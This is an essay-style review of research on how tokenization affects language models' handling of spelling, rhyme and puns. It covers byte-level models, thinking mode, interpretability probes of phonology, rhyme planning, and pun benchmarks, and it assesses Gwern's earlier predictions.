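Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, avoided the first problem by training small models from scratch on the same four billion words. They then gave each model 500 practice examples for each of 12 CUTE tasks. After training on these examples alone, the byte-level model scored 97.5% and the token-based model 46.4%. When the examples made up only 1% of a larger body of ordinary text, the scores were 55.8% and 33.1%. Visible letters gave a large advantage both times, but the byte-level model also needed concentrated practice to do the tasks well. Ordinary text contains few requests to swap the letters of a word, so training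 on it does little to teach a model how.

A natural experiment supports the same conclusion. Edman and Fraser cite an earlier finding that token-based models, given a few examples, score close to 100% on an Amharic version of CUTE, although they have seen very little Amharic. Their tokenizers typically have no merges for such a rare script, so the models read it as bytes. They may therefore handle Amharic letters better than English ones.

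Rabe and colleagues kept the tokens but gave the model information about their spelling. Their "spelling bee embeddings" add a second set of values, computed from the token's first 16 bytes and their positions, to each token's usual values. A model of roughly 800 million parameters trained this way scored 27.4% at counting a letter, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary version, and 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position, compared with 10.3%. Asked how many r's are in "strawberry", it answered three, while the ordinary version answered two. Neither version correctly reversed any of 100 words. Both kept writing the words forwards, so the added spelling information didn't teach the model how to reverse them.

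The new embeddings also made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text, which the researchers equate to a reduction of about 8% in training computation. Spelling can't account for all of the improvement, because the model still predicted text a little better than the baseline when they gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random.

### Writing the letters out

Thinking mode removes most of the difference between tokens and bytes. With it, the token version of Qwen3.8 scored 89.4% on CUTE and the byte version scored 91.2%. The token version can spell, so it can write s, t, r, a, w and so on as separate tokens before it answers. This has the same effect as applying Gwern's spacing trick to the input, because each letter is then in the context window, where the model can read it in later steps.

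Thinking also lets a model work in steps, which helps even when the letters are visible. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on four Chinese tasks: counting a character, naming the character at a given position, finding a character's position, and reversing a string. Without thinking, the token version scored between 6% and 23% and the byte version between 25% and 37%. With thinking, the byte version scored 93% on reversal and 100% on the other three. The byte version received the same characters with and without thinking, so its failures without thinking must have had another cause. The most likely is the one Gwern suggested for parity, that a single pass allows too few steps.

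The method is slow. The token version often wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens to answer one small question. When deleting a word from a sentence, it averaged 3,306 tokens and hit the length limit in 36 of 100 attempts. The byte version hit its limit in 43 of 100 attempts on that task and 53 of 100 on judging similar spellings, so its 91.2% result partly reflects attempts that were cut off before the reasoning ended.

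By November 2025, leading models answered the plain "strawberry" question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues could still trip up GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini with slight changes. Gemini failed when they added an extra r to the word and a distracting remark in brackets. They suspected that developers had trained some models on the question itself. If so, a correct answer shows little about counting in general. Their examples were hand-picked, so they don't give an error rate, and the models are now several generations old. Qwen3.8's scores are a better guide to late 2026. It is far smaller than the leading models, but with thinking it did most letter tasks correctly, scoring 93% or more on counting characters and finding their positions.

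### What bytes cost

Reading bytes can also make a model worse at questions about characters. In the original Qwen3.8, nearly every Chinese character is a token or part of one, and the model has learned facts about the character in that form. In the byte version, a character is three bytes, each of which also occurs in many other characters, so the model has to combine them before it can recall anything about the character. When answering without thinking, the byte version scored 57.5% at picking a character with the same pronunciation as another, down from 96.5%, and 47% on stroke counts, down from 63%. Thinking recovered much of the loss on pronunciation but not on stroke counts, where the byte version scored 34% against the token version's 69%. Reasoning can help a model count the r's in a word it can spell, but not work out a fact it has lost.

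The main drawback of the byte version is that it is slower. It takes as long to process each byte as the original takes to process each token, and an English token holds about five characters. On the same hardware, it wrote 24 English characters a second, compared with 115 for the original, and it took 30 seconds to read a 64-kilobyte Chinese text that the original read in under five. Edman and Fraser's small token-based model generated text 3.6 times as fast as their byte-level one. Gwern's remark that character-level models need relatively little extra computation with the right architecture doesn't apply to models that process every byte in full.

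Most developers of byte-level models therefore group the bytes again inside the network. *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*, published in *Nature* in October 2026 by researchers from LMU Munich, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, describes a method for converting token-based models into byte-level models of this type. According to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the conversion needs less than 1% of the training such a model would normally take and largely preserves the original's performance. The researchers' Bolmo, converted from the open model Olmo, scores 78.6% on CUTE, against 72.9% for its token-based counterpart.

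Edman and Fraser think the gain is small because most of Bolmo's layers work on word-sized groups of the bytes it reads, which hides the letters again. In their experiments, when the spelling examples were mixed into ordinary text, the small model most like Bolmo scored 17.8%, below the token-based model and well below the plain byte-level model's 55.8%. A model that alternated between layers that work on bytes and layers that work on words kept more of the spelling ability while training up to twice as fast as the plain byte-level model.

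Other developers report that bytes can save money overall. HKUNLP's *EvaByte* (2025), a byte-level model, rivals token-based models trained on five times as much data and generates text up to twice as fast. Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I* (October 2026) describes a network that learns how to group bytes and matches an open three-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the computation and data. If savings of this size carry over to the largest models, laboratories will have a financial reason to drop BPE, unrelated to spelling. But Cartesia's network still groups its bytes, and if Edman and Fraser are right about grouping, dropping the tokenizer won't by itself make such a model good with letters.

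## Can a model that sees neither letters nor sounds rhyme and pun?

Rhyme is the hardest case for Gwern's argument because tokens hide the letters and English letters are a poor guide to pronunciation. "Though" and "tough" end in the same four letters but don't rhyme, while "night" and "kite" rhyme despite their different endings. A model that received every letter separately would still have to learn from text alone how people pronounce them. Exposing the letters might do little even if Gwern is right, so a failed reformatting test is weaker evidence against him here than in arithmetic.

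Only some puns depend on sound. A homographic pun uses two meanings of one spelling, so a model can understand it from the meanings alone. A heterographic pun replaces a word with one that sounds like it. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) gives the example "I bought a boat because it was for sail", which works only if the reader connects "sail" with "sale".

### What GPT-3 got wrong

Gwern found that GPT-3 rhymed reasonably often. It could define rhymes and puns accurately and attempted them in the right places, but the words it chose didn't sound right. It didn't have this problem with one-liners that relied on meaning. He wondered whether GPT-3 had learned from the puns in its training text that a joke is a sensible story ending in an arbitrary word.

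He also cites failures that other people found. In 2021, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on more than 2,000 limericks, but it still wrote lines that were too long and didn't rhyme, except when it repeated its training examples. GPT-3 did well on vocabulary in a trivia company's test, but its two worst categories were wordplay and questions heavy with puns.

Gwern then tried to give GPT-3 the sounds directly, using the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which has a symbol for each sound. He put IPA versions of the rhyming words at the start, middle or end of lines, and he tried ordinary spelling with spaces between the letters. GPT-3 could write more English words in IPA than he expected. But none of the formats produced a breakthrough like the ones he had seen with sums, anagrams and acrostics.

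This result should have made him somewhat less confident. He concluded only that he couldn't test whether GPT-3 would rhyme if given a proper encoding. That is defensible, since IPA in a prompt helps only if the model has learned to connect the symbols with ordinary words. But his claim about rhyme still lacks the kind of evidence that made his case on arithmetic persuasive.

Branwen had predicted that neither prompts nor scale would improve GPT-3's rhyming much, and DeepMind's Gopher seemed to confirm his prediction about scale. Gopher had 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion and was considerably better in general, but it also used BPE and also couldn't write rhyming poetry.

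### ChatGPT starts to rhyme

In November 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. Both had gone through preference training, which trains a model further to give answers that human raters like. ChatGPT could write couplets and quatrains at length with flawless rhymes, many of which were not the clichéd pairs found in pop songs. Gwern was extremely surprised. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, denied that the company had done anything special, such as adding rhyming dictionaries, converting text to the International Phonetic Alphabet or changing the tokenizer.

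On 9 December, the Twitter user tomgoldsteincs (2022), also puzzled, posted conversations with ChatGPT and asked, "Should this be possible? Think about the tokenizer." One reply pointed out that the training data must have included rhyme-finding websites. Another reported that ChatGPT struggled with endings that are spelled the same but pronounced differently. An example is the "-ough" in "though" and "tough". We would expect this mistake from a model that had learned spelling patterns better than sounds.

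Gwern gave an explanation in a forum thread about mode collapse, a trained model's tendency to produce a narrow range of outputs. He thought the base model had memorized more rhyming pairs than he had realized. During preference training, raters compared poems and favoured those that rhymed, because any literate English speaker can tell whether a poem rhymes, while good free verse is much harder to judge. Their ratings trained a reward model that scored ChatGPT's answers, but the reward model also read BPE tokens and could recognize only rhymes it had memorized. ChatGPT therefore learned to stick to memorized rhymes, in cheerful and very regular quatrains. It did badly when Gwern asked about rhymes and puns it hadn't chosen, and gave six different wrong explanations of a simple pun he had made up.

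He cites two papers from 2023 in support. Sawicki and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imitate Walt Whitman, who is famous for unrhymed verse, and mostly got rhymed four-line stanzas. Even with 17 example poems in the prompt, only about 25% of the imitations avoided that pattern. Jentzsch and Kersting had ChatGPT tell 1,008 jokes, and over 90% were the same 25 jokes. In a small comparison of his own, Gwern later gave GPT-4 and the older davinci-002 the same opening, which announced a non-rhyming poem about pizza. Davinci-002 wrote a bad poem without rhymes, while GPT-4 wrote one that rhymed.

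All this is good evidence of mode collapse, but weak evidence that ChatGPT memorized its rhymes. Raters who like rhyme would push a model towards quatrains however well it understood sound. A commenter in the thread observed that Claude, which also reads tokens, didn't collapse this way. Gwern agreed and attributed the difference to Anthropic's training method, which relied on text generated from written principles and so was less likely to reward rhyme. If that explanation is right, the tokenizer alone doesn't cause the collapse.

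### Does this save the prediction?

Another commenter had asked ChatGPT to rhyme unusual words, and it got many right but made a few weird mistakes. Gwern replied that this let ChatGPT choose its own answers, so it could use pairs it had memorized. In a proper test, he said, the tester would choose two words and ask whether they rhyme, use newly invented words, or ask the model to explain a pun it didn't write.

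ChatGPT doesn't refute the literal prediction, which was about prompts and scale, because its rhyming seems to have come from further training. But Gwern's reason for the prediction was that BPE had erased phonetics from the training data, and preference training doesn't put phonetics back. He calls such training superficial and believes it mostly hides or reveals what a model can already do, so the base model must have contained most of what ChatGPT needed to rhyme. Gwern had treated other users' failure to get fluent rhymes out of GPT-3 as confirmation of his prediction. ChatGPT's base model was newer than GPT-3, so the comparison isn't exact, but by his own maxim, failing to find the right prompt doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

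His demand for harder tests is fair. In the 2020 essay, at least in its edited form, he already concedes that GPT-3 had memorized some common rhymes and says it fails on novel rhymes and on words the tester specifies. The commenter partly met this demand by choosing one unusual word for each pair, but didn't report any counts. Outsiders don't know what ChatGPT's training data contained, so someone defending his view can attribute almost any correct rhyme between real words to memory. We can get further by using invented words or by looking inside the network.

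### Sounds inside the network

In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) looked for information about how words sound in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's internal values, to predict which sounds a word contains from the values for its token. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when they used random values. It ignores the order of the sounds, so it can't distinguish "tack" from "cat", which don't rhyme.

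The probe supplied a direction in the network's values for each vowel. In a second experiment, the researchers used these directions to shift the token for "leet" from the "ee" vowel towards the vowel in "bet", and the model's suggested rhymes tended to change to words with the new vowel. Memorizing which words go with "leet" would not by itself explain this change.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested how models choose between "a" and "an", which depends on the first sound of the next word. Kim and Lee trained a classifier on words like "banana" and "apple", where the first letter gives the right answer, and tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "university". It classified all 41 exceptions correctly in a Llama model, 39 of 41 in a Qwen model and 49 of 50 in a Gemma model. They then invented 500 tokens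 the models had never seen and changed only the part of the tokens' values that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds. This shifted all three models from "a" towards "an", so the models were using a general feature of sound and had not just memorized an article for each word.

This is close to the test with new words that Gwern asked for, but it covers an easier problem. Ordinary text is full of phrases like "an hour", which reveal how a word begins, but almost nothing outside verse reveals how it ends. The invented tokens also had no spelling, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could work out the sound of an unfamiliar written word.

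The best evidence on word endings comes from Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets and checked the endings against a pronouncing dictionary. The largest model they analysed in detail, with 14 billion parameters, produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if we count matching vowels such as "craze" and "page". Smaller models did worse. The larger models represented a rhyme like "-ayed" as separate vowel and consonant features, which responded to several spellings of the same sound, as in a couplet that rhymed "stayed" with "laid". When the researchers replaced these features with those of another rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. These models don't fit Gwern's account of GPT-3 well, in which every rhyme is a separately memorized association between tokens.

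### Exposing the letters, six years later

*How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) repeated Gwern's spacing experiment with better methods. Liao and Shi put slashes between the letters of words, so that "boy" became b/o/y, and trained probes to tell 200 rhyming pairs from 200 non-rhyming ones. The rhyming words in each pair had different last three letters, so the probes couldn't rely on shared endings. Guessing would score 50%. The table shows the best result from any layer they report.

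| Model | Ordinary text | Letters separated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.1 billion parameters) | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 72.4% | 83.9% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 79.8% | 85.1% |
| ByT5-small, reads bytes (0.3 billion) | 80.1% | not tested |
| ByT5-base, reads bytes (0.6 billion) | 81.0% | not tested |

GPT-2, which shares GPT-3's tokenizer, gained almost 13 points. The smaller ByT5 model, which reads bytes, did about as well on ordinary text as token-based models more than twenty times its size. Both results support Gwern's argument. Tokens obscure rhyme, and letters help even in English. But Mistral and Llama had made up most of GPT-2's deficit without any change to the text. They are larger and had more training data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale alone, but it was not minor.

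When Liao and Shi asked models directly whether words rhymed, the slashes did not reliably improve the answers. This may explain Gwern's failure in 2020, because he judged GPT-3 by the verse it wrote and would have missed an improvement in its internal information that didn't affect its output.

Liao and Shi trained Llama 3.1 further on 1,200 pronunciation exercises and 3,000 ordinary conversations, with IPA versions of some words added. The model got better at judging rhymes, counting syllables and transcribing pronunciation, but lost about one point on each of two general tests. Gwern's proposal to put IPA in the training text was similar.

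### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Gwern also suspected that ChatGPT was planning its rhymes, because it seemed too good at them to be looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. He suggested that interpretability researchers look for a plan. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the first word of the second line. The researchers then inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with that word 70% of the time, often changing the rest of the line to suit it.

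They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and the result does not hold for every model that rhymes. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same mechanism in four open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. When he replaced all the information at the line break with information from a poem that had a different rhyme, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he replaced nothing. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that larger models begin to show signs of planning at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen found that even the larger Qwen-3 models mostly wrote the second line with little planning, then retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line near the end.

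Planning helps explain how a model with patchy knowledge of sound can write good verse. If it picks the rhyme first, it can pick one it has learned well. Gwern thought ChatGPT was doing this, and it is a good reason not to judge a model's understanding of rhyme by its poems.

### Questions the model did not choose

Models do much worse when someone else picks the words. *Phun-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese sound tasks, separates knowing pronunciations from using them, noting that a model may recall how words are pronounced, perhaps from online dictionaries, and still struggle to judge whether they rhyme. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), a study of Modern Greek, models working alone reached at most 54% accuracy at identifying rhymes, and almost none of their poems met the required rhyme scheme. When a rule-based program checked the sounds and sent back failed poems, 73.1% were valid. Greek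 spelling is a far better guide to pronunciation than English spelling, so irregular spelling can't be the main cause of these failures.

Prompts can recover some of the loss. *P-CoT* (2025) describes prompts that guide a model through a problem about sounds as a teacher would. It reports better results with these prompts than with worked examples alone on tasks such as finding five rhymes for "education". That is evidence against a general claim that prompting can't help, although the models tested were newer than GPT-3.

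Invented words should be the cleanest test, but the closest recent study is about meaning rather than sound. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) asked Italian speakers which of two made-up Italian words was closer in meaning to a real one. Five language models agreed with individual speakers between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. A much simpler model that builds words from overlapping strings of letters agreed 66.3% of the time. The researchers suggest tokenization and gaps in the training data as possible causes of the language models' lower agreement.

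Zangari and Marcuzzo collected 128 puns from websites, memory and their own invention, and rewrote each one as an ordinary sentence. GPT-4o distinguished the two well, scoring about 87 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed puns and false alarms. The researchers then ruined 200 puns by replacing the key word. In one version, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" ended in "brag gone" instead. GPT-4o, the best model overall, correctly rejected as non-puns only 33% of the versions with a sound-alike replacement, and at most 59% of those with any other kind.

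Gwern had predicted something like this when he wrote that ChatGPT would treat anything in the format of a joke as a joke and invent an explanation. But not all the errors are evidence of a tokenizer problem. Among 80 wrong answers from GPT-4o, 66 relied on a meaning that the context didn't support, and 50 paired words too different in sound or spelling to make a pun. GPT-4o also found "brag gone" more convincing than a random word, which a model with no information about sound or spelling should not have done. It had probably detected the resemblance but failed to notice that the sentence no longer made sense.

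Smaller models still have particular trouble with sound. *PunGraph* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B named the wrong hidden word in a heterographic pun, its answer often sounded little like the right one. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) finds language models especially good at writing homographic puns, which need no knowledge of sound. By 2024 Gwern had softened his verdict, writing that GPT-4 could explain brand-new jokes quite capably but was less reliable on puns.

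The results in *Words at Play* (2026) suggest that missing sound is not the whole problem. The paper compared three volunteers with models that take recorded speech as input, using random samples of 60 items per task. The best models matched the volunteers on some tasks but were far worse at working out what a pun meant.
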